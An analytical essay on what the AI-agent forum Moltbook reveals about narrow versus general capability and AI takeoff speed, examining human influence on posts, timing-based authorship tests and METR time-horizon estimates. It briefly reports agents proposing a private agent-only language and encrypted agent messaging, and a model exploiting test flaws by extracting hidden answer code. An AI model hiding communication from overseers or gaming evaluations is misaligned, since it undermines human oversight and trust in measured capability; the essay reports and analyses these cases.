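# Narrow capability in new contexts versus general capability: how to judge what a surprising AI display says about takeoff

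## What happened on Moltbook, and the terms needed to judge it

On 28 January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, an internet forum laid out like Reddit, where the rules let only AI agents post but humans could read. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. By 31 January the site was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day across about 2,200 topic communities called submolts. A few days later the site's counter passed 1.6 million agents, but Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers had found only about 17,000 human owners behind them.

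The episode is a useful test case for a wider problem. When an AI system does something striking in a new setting, observers have to decide whether AI has become more general or whether an old ability is being used somewhere new. Their answer affects how fast they should expect AI to go from roughly human level to far beyond it.

The content of the posts caught the public's attention. One agent set up a religion, Crustafarianism, with a website, five tenets and 64 "prophets", who were the first 64 agents to join. The agent's owner said this happened overnight. The blogger Scott Alexander, who toured the site after its first weekend for Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, also found a rival faith called Emergence, which one agent promoted under hundreds of posts, and a plan for an agents' strike on 1 March, for which two other agents had volunteered. The German broadcaster DW described a submolt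 for affectionate complaints about human users. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that a post complaining that "the humans are screenshotting us" led other agents to propose a private, agent-only language. However, The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* attributes a viral post of this kind to human pranksters.

Many posts were more mundane. When Alexander compiled *Best Of Moltbook*, an earlier tour on Astral Codex Ten, the most upvoted post described a routine coding job done well. The second most upvoted, written in Chinese, was about the embarrassment of forgetting things, and its author had registered a second account after losing track of the first.

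Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March 2026 and to bring its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). By June the site listed about 2.9 million registered agents, roughly 207,000 of them as human-verified.

### How the agents got there

A language model on its own takes in text, returns text and stops. An *agent* is a language model given tools and run in a loop, so it can take many actions without a person prompting each one. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory files, schedule and standing instructions.

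On Moltbook the usual scaffold was OpenClaw, a free program by Peter Steinberger that runs continuously on the owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A gateway manages connections and runs the tools. Skills are text files that explain how to do particular tasks. The heartbeat is a scheduler that wakes the agent at intervals to work through a checklist. Many of the agents used Anthropic's Claude as their model.

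*Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026), written two days after the launch, describes how an agent joined. Its owner sent it one message with a link to a skill file on Moltbook's server. The agent downloaded the file, followed its commands to register an account, and sent back a link that the owner used to claim the account by posting on X. The skill file also had the agent add an item to its heartbeat checklist, telling it to fetch a fresh instruction file from Moltbook every four hours or more and follow it. Zerhoudi and colleagues give the interval as 30 minutes in the version they studied. From then on, the agent would check the feed, perhaps comment or post, and go idle until the next heartbeat.

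These mechanics explain some of what looked uncanny. A timer and a file from Moltbook's server can make an agent seem to act on its own initiative when it posts at three in the morning while its owner sleeps. The timer starts the agent, and the file, which includes advice such as "be the friend who shows up", directs it to the feed. The models also did not change over that weekend. An OpenClaw agent keeps its memory in text files, and the network that produces the words stays as its developer trained it. The models were as general on 27 January, before the site existed, as they were on 31 January. So a display of this kind can show at most that a model was already more general than anyone had noticed, not that it was becoming more general.

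### Takeoff, old news, or not real yet

Andrej Karpathy, formerly director of AI at Tesla, called Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". Elon Musk went further and saw "the very early stages of the singularity", a point after which AI-driven change outruns human foresight. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reacted similarly but more carefully in *Import AI 443*, comparing the site to a Wright brothers demonstration. Most earlier experiments had connected tens or perhaps hundreds of agents, while Moltbook connected tens of thousands in messy real-world conditions. Clark's comparison does not imply that Moltbook worked well.

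Others were less surprised. The AI policy writer Dean Ball, who admitted he had not looked closely, thought it "cute and entirely unsurprising". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long surveys of AI news, said no particular event had surprised him and the main surprise was how clichéd most of the posts were. He still valued the experiment because he had not been confident it would go this way. Willison told The New York Times that the bots' conspiratorial talk came from their training on huge collections of text, including dystopian science fiction. Alexander made a related point about the site's Reddit-like format. Reddit is a major source of training data, so he thought models ought to be unusually good at imitating Redditors, compared with other tasks.

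Alexander's verdict after the weekend was "not too real yet". He asked whether the agents' posts had real causes and effects, and left aside whether the agents feel anything. If an agent posts that it hates working on its owner's cryptocurrency site, does the site exist, and would the agent avoid similar work if given the choice? If a religion forbids using tools on the Sabbath, do its members' owners find their projects delayed one day a week? An agent that passed tests like these would be doing something real.

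Moltbook mostly failed. After three days, Alexander found many abandoned projects, few of which had attracted more than one or two agents offering to help. He suspected that the exceptions, including Crustafarianism, relied on human guidance or a prompt that kept an agent at the same job. But he expected the failure to be temporary, because he attributed it to the short length of the tasks that models could then finish unaided, and that length was growing fast.

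Karpathy called the site a "dumpster fire" and advised people not to run the software on their computers, Futurism reported. He conceded that he might be overhyping what was visible that day, but he stood by his view of large networks of agents in principle. He said nobody had seen 150,000 fairly capable agents, each with its own data and tools, share one public scratchpad before. He thought most of the disagreement was between people who look at what the agents can do now and people who look at how fast they are improving.

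That is a fair description of the disagreement, but a slope requires two points, and one weekend on one site supplies only one. The other has to come from elsewhere, and the slope depends on what is being measured. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Google put 25 agents into a simulated town called Smallville. Going from 25 agents to 150,000 in three years is a very steep increase, but it measures only the number of agents. A takeoff forecast depends on how much more each agent can do and how much more they can do together.

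Ball's lack of surprise also needs careful interpretation. Someone who already expected capable agents to behave like this learns little from seeing them do it, whether they expected a fast takeoff or a slow one. "Unsurprising" describes the observer's earlier forecast, so it should not reassure anybody by itself.

### Capability and setting

A *narrow capability* is an ability that holds for one kind of task and is a poor guide to performance on others. The standard example is a chess engine, which can't translate a letter however high its chess rating is. A *general capability* lets a system do well across many kinds of task, including ones nobody prepared it for. Success at one task is a reason to expect success at untried kinds of task if the ability behind it is general, but if the ability is narrow, it justifies confidence about very similar tasks and not much else.

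Narrow and general capability differ by degree, and they are hard to tell apart in language models because the same network writes forum posts, fixes code and translates letters. Someone who watches only the forum cannot see which of these skills depend on one another. Alexander's remark about Redditors concerns this problem, since writing fluent forum posts could be the narrowest skill of a model trained on a great deal of forum talk.

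A *new setting* is a place, audience or set of partners in which people have not used a model before, whether or not its abilities have changed. Moltbook was clearly a new setting, because the agents were talking to other agents, anyone on the internet could watch, and the agents drew on details from their owners' real working lives. People can easily mistake something no one has seen a model do in a particular setting for something no earlier model could do, and many did in the last days of January.

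### Takeoff, and two ways to measure its speed

*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), to AI far beyond human level, or superintelligence. In the classic definition from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, takeoff speed is how long this transition takes.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, objects that both endpoints are hard to pin down. People with the very shortest timelines often have a mild version of AGI in mind, which makes takeoff start earlier and look longer even if they expect the same things to happen in the world. Cotra prefers to measure an outcome, the speed of progress in physical technology. She supposes that at some point in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and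 spacecraft. She then asks how many years' worth of progress those fields will make in each calendar year, measured against the average pace of human discovery and improvement over the last 20 years or so.

If *r* stands for that number, *r* = 1 is business as usual. On the fast view, full automation of AI research starts a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next (an *intelligence explosion*). Vastly superhuman systems follow within months, while physical technology hardly changes. Afterwards *r* becomes enormous, and inventions that would have taken people centuries arrive in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the loop also exists but cannot start until machines also do the physical work behind AI, such as making the hardware. Progress is more gradual, and signs of it appear in the physical world before AI can do all of science, but the world still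 becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks of AI hold a third view, on which *r* stays close to 1 and there is no takeoff.

One of Cotra's examples is a country with a six-month lead in AI. That lead amounts to *r*/2 years of technology. If *r* is 2, the country is one year ahead in weapons, which is an advantage but hardly a decisive one. For it to be two centuries ahead, *r* has to be 400. People who agree about when human-level AI will arrive can therefore disagree completely about whether the first country to reach it will be able to dictate to everyone else.

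By Cotra's measure, Moltbook itself contributed nothing, because the agents' discussions of consciousness did not improve batteries or any other technology. The site could matter to takeoff only indirectly, as evidence about abilities that might one day let AI systems do the work of scientists and engineers, particularly AI researchers.

### What could explain such a display

Suppose an agent founds a religion, and the religion acquires scripture and followers. There are at least four ways this could have come about.

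People may have produced this behaviour. An owner can tell an agent to start a religion, or write the scripture and have the agent post it, and Li concluded that humans were involved in some way in most of the viral material. If people did produce the behaviour, it gives no reason to change a forecast of AI progress, though the episode might still be a reason to reconsider how easily people are fooled.

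The other possibility is that an old ability met a new setting. The model could already write scripture and play a part in a forum thread, and Schlicht gave it a forum. In that case, a forecast of takeoff speed should barely change, since models are no better than they were, but we should expect more surprises. If a website that one man and his AI assistant built in a few days could bring out behaviour that startled experienced observers, existing models probably have other abilities that nobody has yet put to use. This unused ability is usually called a *capability overhang*. It can make the effects of AI arrive in jumps even while underlying progress is smooth.

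A third possibility is that the group did something no single agent could. The economist Alex Tabarrok read Moltbook this way and declared that the emerging superintelligence is a network, not a machine. If he is right, forecasters who track one model at a time are tracking the wrong thing. Anyone with enough computing power can run more copies of a model and connect them better without waiting for a company to train its successor, so collective ability could rise faster than the record of individual models suggests. But a large crowd doesn't establish this, because a hundred thousand agents could each write a manifesto without the group doing anything that one agent couldn't.

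The remaining explanation is that the model was more general than its predecessors, or than anyone had measured. This explanation should change a takeoff forecast the most, because whatever let the model cope with an unfamiliar society of agents would also help it with other unfamiliar work, including AI research, where the feedback loop starts. But behavior on a forum is weaker evidence for this explanation than for the others, because generality covers many kinds of task and a forum shows only one.

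Real cases will usually have more than one explanation. For example, an owner might suggest a religion, the model might fill it out with phrases from its training data, and a few other agents might add verses because their checklists include visiting the feed. Judging such a case means working out which part of the behaviour each explanation covers and whether any of it remains unexplained.

That suggests an order for the checks. The first is whether a person wrote the posts, because if so there is no machine behaviour to explain. The second is whether the same model could already do the same things elsewhere, a comparison that takes little effort and explains a great deal. If something is still unexplained, the third is whether the agents adapted to the setting by changing what they did in response to one another and to results, and the fourth is whether the group achieved more than its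 best member would have alone.

A behaviour must pass all these checks before it raises the two questions that bear directly on takeoff: whether the ability speeds up AI research, and whether gains in work that a computer can check spread to work that requires judgement. Evidence from inside AI companies can also help answer both questions. How far to revise the forecast depends on the answers. Danger needs a separate assessment in every case, because an agent with access to its owner's passwords can do harm without any new ability.

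## Finding out who produced the behaviour

A manifesto that a person typed under an agent's name is not evidence about language models, so the first thing to check is who wrote it. This matters most for the famous posts, because people chose which ones to pass around. Platformer reported that many of the most popular X posts about Moltbook were fake. One appeared to show an agent publishing its owner's credit card details, and another showed a supposed entry test for bots that required 10,000 clicks in under a second. Li recounts that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site.

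### How people could shape a post

The most direct way for a person to produce an agent's post was to write it without the agent. *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz's report on what it found on 31 January, describes a database that anyone on the internet could read and edit. The database held every registered agent's key, so an outsider could post as any of them. The researchers confirmed that they could edit posts by changing a live one. A person could also pass off a post as an agent's with a simple web request, because Moltbook had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI. Moltbook closed the holes within hours, which stopped strangers from using stolen keys, but owners could still use their own keys to write their agents' posts.

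Other owners influenced their agents through prompts. Alexander searched X for people who had disclosed theirs and described four cases on Astral Codex Ten. Most of the prompts were some version of "be crazy" or "go viral". He would find it moderately interesting if such prompts were typical, because an agent told to go viral still has to work out how, whereas one told to start a religion or organise a strike is only following an order. But four cases are very few, and owners with more specific prompts had less reason to share them.

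Owners also wrote the files that an agent reads whenever it wakes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how these files set an agent's beliefs, tone and posting rules, which makes it "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor". In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 owners whose agents wrote unusually distinctive posts. Of these owners, 45% had given the agent a persona and 53% had supplied material of their own. One of the 11 owners they interviewed, an artist, had fed his agent theology, an invented pseudo-religion and slug biology. He was still surprised when themes appeared that he had "never explicitly told it". Readers would give the model too much credit for those posts if they didn't know what he had fed it, but they might give it too little if they didn't also know that some of the themes surprised him.

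One person could also run many agents. Wiz found 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. But Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, told Fortune that he had directed his agent to register a million accounts. If the total includes those, the remaining agents come to about 30 per owner. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that all but eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles had a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. I don't think this evidence is enough to rule them out, because one person can open several X accounts and 71% of these had neither a picture nor a biography.

 

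Li found what looks like a bot farm. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February, and their comments on the same post were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concluded that one person ran all four.

The site's files also supplied topics. Moltbook's skill file suggested sharing something the agent had helped "your human" with, and Li found the phrase "my human" or a variant in 17% of content from before the security breach. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 63% of all posts were in one community, "general", the only one named in the instruction files' code examples. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the agents' checklist to tell them not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts then fell by 48%.

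### Li's timing test

Outsiders could rarely see an owner's prompts, so Li looked for human influence in the timestamps. An agent left to itself wakes on a fixed schedule, so its posts should be evenly spaced. The spacing becomes uneven when an owner steps in at other times.

To measure this, Li put each agent's posts in order and calculated the time gaps between them, discarding gaps of less than a second as duplicates. Li excluded comments because agents often comment in reaction to something. Li then calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps (how far they typically lie from their average) divided by the average gap. Dividing by the average allows comparison between agents on different schedules, such as every four hours and every six.

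If an agent's posts are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.2 hours apart, the average gap is 4.04 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.10, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.03. If the gaps are instead 0.2, 9, 1, 0.5 and 14 hours, the average is not much longer, at 4.94 hours, but the standard deviation is about 5.6 and the coefficient about 1.1. Li treated a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence, and left values in between unclassified.

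The data covered 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents from the site's first two weeks. Only 9,838 agents had the five posts needed for a score, so the method could not classify the other 82%. It classified 15.3% of the scored agents as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear.

Li then traced six viral phenomena to the earliest post containing the relevant keywords and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Crustafarianism, cryptocurrency promotion and talk of consciousness each began with an irregular poster. The first anti-human manifesto came from an agent with an unclear score of 0.88, but Li still attributed the genre to people because its share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after the site went down and came back. Li attributed the phrase "my human" to the site's suggestions and reached no conclusion about secret languages.

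That last result is weaker than it sounds. Li could score the originators of only four of the six. Since 15.3% of scored agents count as autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51). Li also relied on style, and inferred human involvement in the founding post of Crustafarianism because it was absurdist and announced that exactly 63 prophet seats remained, but language models can easily write that sort of thing.

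### The shutdown as a natural experiment

A timing score needs some outside check, and the security breach at Moltbook seemed to provide one by accident. The breach took the site offline on 31 January, for about 44 hours according to Li. Moltbook reset every agent's login before it came back, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

This is a natural experiment because an outside event affected all the agents at once, however their owners ran them. If the scores separate human-run agents from autonomous ones, the two groups should have returned at different times. Li expected attentive owners to bring their agents back first. He reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

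Li also reports the reverse. The autonomous share of active authors jumped to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February, and Li's explanation is that scheduled agents did not need to be reconnected and resumed before the owners did. The two accounts cannot both be right, and if either order of return would have counted as confirmation, the experiment confirms very little.

Li's dates are also a problem. Li says the site went down at 17:35 on 31 January and returned at 13:25 on 3 February, 68 hours later. A return on 2 February would make the outage 44 hours, and would also fit the 101 comments Li counts from the four flooding accounts on 2 February. If the site returned that day, Li's "first six hours" were part of the second day.

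The shutdown may have created some of the irregularity. Li describes removing very short gaps but does not mention removing the one caused by the outage. Consider an agent that posts exactly every four hours, 12 times before the outage and 12 times after it. It has 22 gaps of four hours and one of 44, which gives a coefficient of about 1.4. The agent would be classified as human-influenced even though its only irregular gap came from the outage.

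Li finished the study in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, warned that errors might remain, and released the code so others could check it.

### Other reasons for irregular timing

Even without an outage, a scheduled agent may not post every time it wakes. If it posts with probability *p* each time, independently, the coefficient settles at √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts half the time scores about 0.71, which is an unclear result. To score below 0.5, it must post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes, and Moltbook did not instruct agents to post nearly that often.

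The schedule also changed during the study. Zerhoudi and colleagues established from archived copies of Moltbook's files that it shortened the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted every four hours for five days and then every half hour for five days would score about 1.2, even though it had followed its instructions exactly.

The same researchers examined the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their 40-day study. They found irregular timing in 99 of them, but the median gaps between actions were under four minutes. The busiest agent had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any person can type. Unlike Li's test, this analysis included comments, but it shows that software can be very irregular when it works in bursts.

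The method can also mistake a person's choice for the agent's own. If an owner writes "post manifestos against humanity" into an agent's personality file and then leaves it alone, the agent will post at regular intervals. Regular spacing suggests that nobody stepped in at the moment of posting, but it doesn't show who chose the subject.

Li compared the timing scores with other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, signs of a completed assignment and forced talk about being an AI. These had almost no relation to timing, with an association of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The characteristics of the owners' X accounts were no more closely related to it. Li interprets this to mean that each signal picks up a different kind of human influence. That is possible, but without a set of posts of known origin to test the signals against, nobody can tell which of them work,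 if any. Li's general conclusion that people were involved in much of the viral material is still plausible, given the fake screenshots and the disclosed prompts, but the percentages deserve much less confidence.

### What a human prompt leaves standing

When an owner suggests founding a religion and the agent does everything else, the prompt undermines any claim that the agent was inclined to found religions. It casts much less doubt on what the agent can do, which matters more for a takeoff forecast.

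In his reply to the sceptics, Mowshowitz accepted that the more viral a post was, the likelier it was to be fake in some sense. But he thought most of Moltbook was mostly real, and that nearly all the staged examples were close variations on things AI systems had done elsewhere. Alexander found some support for this when he asked his own Claude to take part and it made comments much like everyone else's.

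This is a fair defence of the general pattern, since one fake screenshot of an agent proposing a secret language does not show that agents never propose one. But the fake is not evidence that they do, so anyone making this defence has to produce the earlier observations. The defence also conflicts with the claim that Moltbook showed something new in January, because it relies on AI systems having already done these things elsewhere.

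### What an investigator should ask for

The best evidence is a full log from the owner's computer. For each post, the log should show whether the scheduler or a message from the owner started the run, what text the model received and what it wrote back. The log should also include discarded attempts, because an owner who generates fifty manifestos and publishes the best one has shaped the result by choosing it, and readers can't tell this from the published text.

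Investigators need the prompts as well as the log, including the personality and memory files and the site's instructions as they stood that day. They can get the site's instructions without the owner's help. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 dated snapshots of Moltbook's instruction files from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages.

The next things to check are who owns the agent, how many agents they run and what they stand to gain. One of Moltbook's best-known agents frightened many people on X by campaigning for encrypted messaging between agents. Alexander found that the agent's own user had made the messaging app it preferred. A linked X account does not prove identity. Astral Codex Ten describes a prankster who used an exploit to make the real X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, vouch for an impostor on Moltbook.

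Timing is useful for checking a log and for spotting accounts that one person runs together, but it is poor evidence by itself. It will often be the only evidence, since Moltbook does not record whether owners drafted or edited their agents' posts, as Lai and colleagues point out. In that case the author remains unknown, but an investigator can still set up a fresh agent with the same model and a neutral prompt to see whether it does the same thing without being asked.

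## Comparing the behaviour with what the model could already do

If the fresh agent also founds a religion, the behaviour comes from the model rather than from one owner's instructions. The second check is then whether someone who knew the model well would have predicted it.

It helps to break the behaviour into parts. Founding Crustafarianism required a doctrine, a website, a way to recruit members and replies to newcomers in the right tone. An investigator can check whether the same model or an older one has done each of these before, and concentrate on whatever has no precedent. Sometimes only the combination is new. Alexander knew that AI systems tend to drift into mysticism and still found Moltbook surprising.

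The prediction has to come before the result, because almost anything looks predictable afterwards. One way to do this is to give an expert the model's name, the prompt and the site's instructions, hide the posts, and ask for written expectations. The agents' own accounts of their past can't replace such a prediction. One agent thanked another for a workflow that it said had stopped it from spending weeks debating software architecture. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, almost took this as evidence that Moltbook was changing real work, until he remembered that no AI could think about architecture for weeks and that agents of this type had existed for only a few weeks.

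### Earlier agent societies

The 25 agents in Smallville, a town simulated in 2023, ran on GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than those used on Moltbook. Each agent kept a written record of what it had seen, drew conclusions from the record and planned its day. The researchers gave one agent the idea of a Valentine's Day party and left the agents to organise it. Over two simulated days the agents spread the invitation, and five of the 12 invited agents turned up.

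In 2024 the company Altera ran Project Sid, which put up to about 1,000 agents into the video game Minecraft. The agents took up different jobs, voted on taxes and spread Pastafarianism, an existing parody of organised religion whose first priests the researchers had planted. Crustafarianism closely resembles Pastafarianism, including its humour. However, a Moltbook agent apparently invented Crustafarianism itself, rather than spreading a human-invented religion as Project Sid's agents did.

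Invention also has precedents. In 2025 Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other without a task, they nearly always turned to the nature of consciousness. Many of these conversations ended in mutual gratitude, spiritual language and talk of bliss. Chatbots had also drawn human users into homemade faiths, which observers sometimes call Spiralism. Alexander describes them as vague, flowery writing about awakening to the light of consciousness, in which the human user is the "Flamebearer". He considers Emergence a minimal version of Spiralism, and notes that the agents on Moltbook produced it without a human. The two copies of Claude had also talked without a human, so this difference is less of a discovery than it might seem.

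*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports about 2.6 million agents on Moltbook, compared with about 65,000 on Chirper.ai, an earlier social network for AI. It also lists Moltbook as the only one of four agent societies whose members have their own memory. That is hard to reconcile with Smallville, where each agent's record of events was central to the design.

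Someone who knew this history could have predicted religions, talk of consciousness and plenty of repetition. Predicting how long the religions would last requires a measure of how much work a model can do before it fails.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

The usual measure is a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

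METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. It then runs an AI agent on every task six times, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve that predicts success from task length:

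P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *k* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the time horizon. If *h* = 4 hours and, for illustration, *k* = 0.86, the model has an 80% chance of finishing a 48-minute task, a 50% chance of finishing a four-hour task and a 36% chance of finishing an eight-hour task.

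These horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long a model can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

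### Alexander's four-hour argument

Alexander noticed that Moltbook's agents were "much better at founding things than continuing them". He connected this with the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, and put that horizon at four hours. (AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives 4 hours 50 minutes.) He thought most of the Moltbook religions had got about as far as a person founding one could get in four hours. He saw the same pattern when agents noticed the spammers on the site, proposed vague remedies and got nowhere.

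If he is right, we can estimate when agents will manage more. Suppose that building up a religion properly takes one person a month of full-time work, or 160 hours. To go from four hours to 160, the horizon has to double about 5.3 times (log₂ 40). That takes about 27 months at one doubling every five months, or 21 months at one every four. Counting from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a model would have an even chance of completing such a project in early 2028 at the slower rate, or in late summer 2027 at the faster one. Starting from 4 hours 50 minutes brings each date forward by only one or two months.

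The calculation treats every doubling as an equal step, which is not quite true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks of about two to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. This steady rise supports Alexander's argument within the range of the data, but the longest tasks were far shorter than a month.

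The same curve could also explain why Crustafarianism and Emergence lasted, which Alexander suspected took human help. With the illustrative numbers above, a model with a four-hour horizon has about a 4% chance of completing a 160-hour project. If agents started 50 religions, we would expect two to succeed without help. This is a loose estimate, because it extends the curve far beyond the tasks it is based on and assumes that the attempts are independent. But it means that a couple of survivors among many failures are poor evidence of human help.

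### Calendar time and working time

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, unlike founding a religion. METR has found that horizons in other fields grow at similar rates but differ greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If Opus 4.5's horizon for running a religion was 24 minutes or 40 hours, the dates above would shift by 3.3 doublings, or 13 to 17 months, earlier or later.

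A bigger problem is that Alexander sometimes treats a project that lasts a month as a month of work. He wondered how agents with a four-hour horizon could organise a strike for 1 March, but the strike needed little work. ClaudeAlliance, the agent that proposed it, wanted agents to switch to open-source models for 24 hours, which would hurt the companies that sell access to models but not the agents' owners. Suppose an agent spends the equivalent of half an hour writing the appeal and five minutes a day for four weeks answering replies. The total is 2 hours 50 minutes, well within the four-hour horizon. The agent also has to remember the date, but it can do that with a line in its memory file and a scheduler that wakes it every few hours. If the strike failed, the more likely reasons are that the agents had no permission to change their own models, or that nothing made them do what they had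 said they would.

The religions are a harder case. By METR's definition, solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. Posting a new verse of scripture every day for a month is also a short task repeated, and Opus 4.5 could do it indefinitely. Working out why converts lose interest, trying something else and learning from the result is more like METR's typical long task, debugging a complicated system, where each step only makes sense given the earlier ones. So the four-hour argument explains fairly well why the religions did not develop, but it explains much less well why agents dropped projects that needed only a little attention each day.

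### Horizons since January 2026

Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* why that number shouldn't be taken literally. METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so the tasks could barely distinguish a good model from a better one. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By March, Cotra, who now works at METR, expected it to be more than 100 hours.

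METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any other public model run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. This cheating made the model's time horizon harder to interpret, because the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored such runs.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgement, where models still did worse than people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra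 can finish tasks of about one human work week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon has doubled three times since Opus 4.5, in under a year. Two more doublings would bring it to 160 hours around the middle of 2027, slightly ahead of the faster of the two schedules above. The current horizon is still well short of Cotra's 100 hours, although the new tasks are not the ones Cotra had in mind.

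The trend is more reliable than the 40-hour figure for November. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would put the November figure anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, but would move the date for a month-long project by only about four months.

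Models also do much worse on the work people actually give them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to calculate horizons at an 80% success rate. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, at roughly nine hours and six hours. Both sets of numbers can be right, because METR gives its agents self-contained tasks with clear instructions, whereas tasks inside a company depend on things that colleagues know and nobody has written down. An internet forum full of other agents is probably more like a company than like METR's tests in this respect.

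Agents' horizons have grown as Alexander forecast, from four hours to 40, but whether their behaviour on forums has changed as he expected is still untested. With the longer horizon, they should now be able to develop a religion about ten times as far. The main studies of Moltbook's posts can't show whether they do, because they cover its first six weeks at most. Comparing posts from January with posts from November would not settle it either. Moltbook rewrote the agents' checklist around 1 March and Meta bought the site soon afterwards, so any difference could come from the models, the instructions or the new management.

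### Gains from the model and gains from the scaffold

An agent can also improve while its model stays the same. Eudaemon_0, the agent that had campaigned for encrypted messaging, adopted the Islamic idea of *ikhlas*, or sincerity, from another agent and kept returning to it. Alexander had seen no other agent do this. He guessed that the owner's messaging app could store another agent's words permanently in the prompt. If so, Eudaemon_0 had a better memory than other agents but not necessarily a better model. The change was not entirely an improvement, because the agent became obsessed with *ikhlas* and brought it up everywhere.

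Scaffolds can divide up work as well as store text. Cotra points out that people rarely do a month-long project in one unbroken stretch, because it is easier to split it up and keep good records. A scaffold could likewise split a 160-hour project into 40 four-hour pieces. A model with a four-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing each piece, so its chance of completing all 40 without a failure is about one in a trillion. If the scaffold can detect each failure and have the model try again, the model needs only about 80 attempts on average.

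That result depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that failures are due to chance, so that retrying works, but GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. The second is that the scaffold can detect failure, which is fairly easy for code that must pass tests and very hard for scripture. Cotra adds that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. Even so, agents had already written a C compiler and a web browser, projects that would have taken a person weeks or months.

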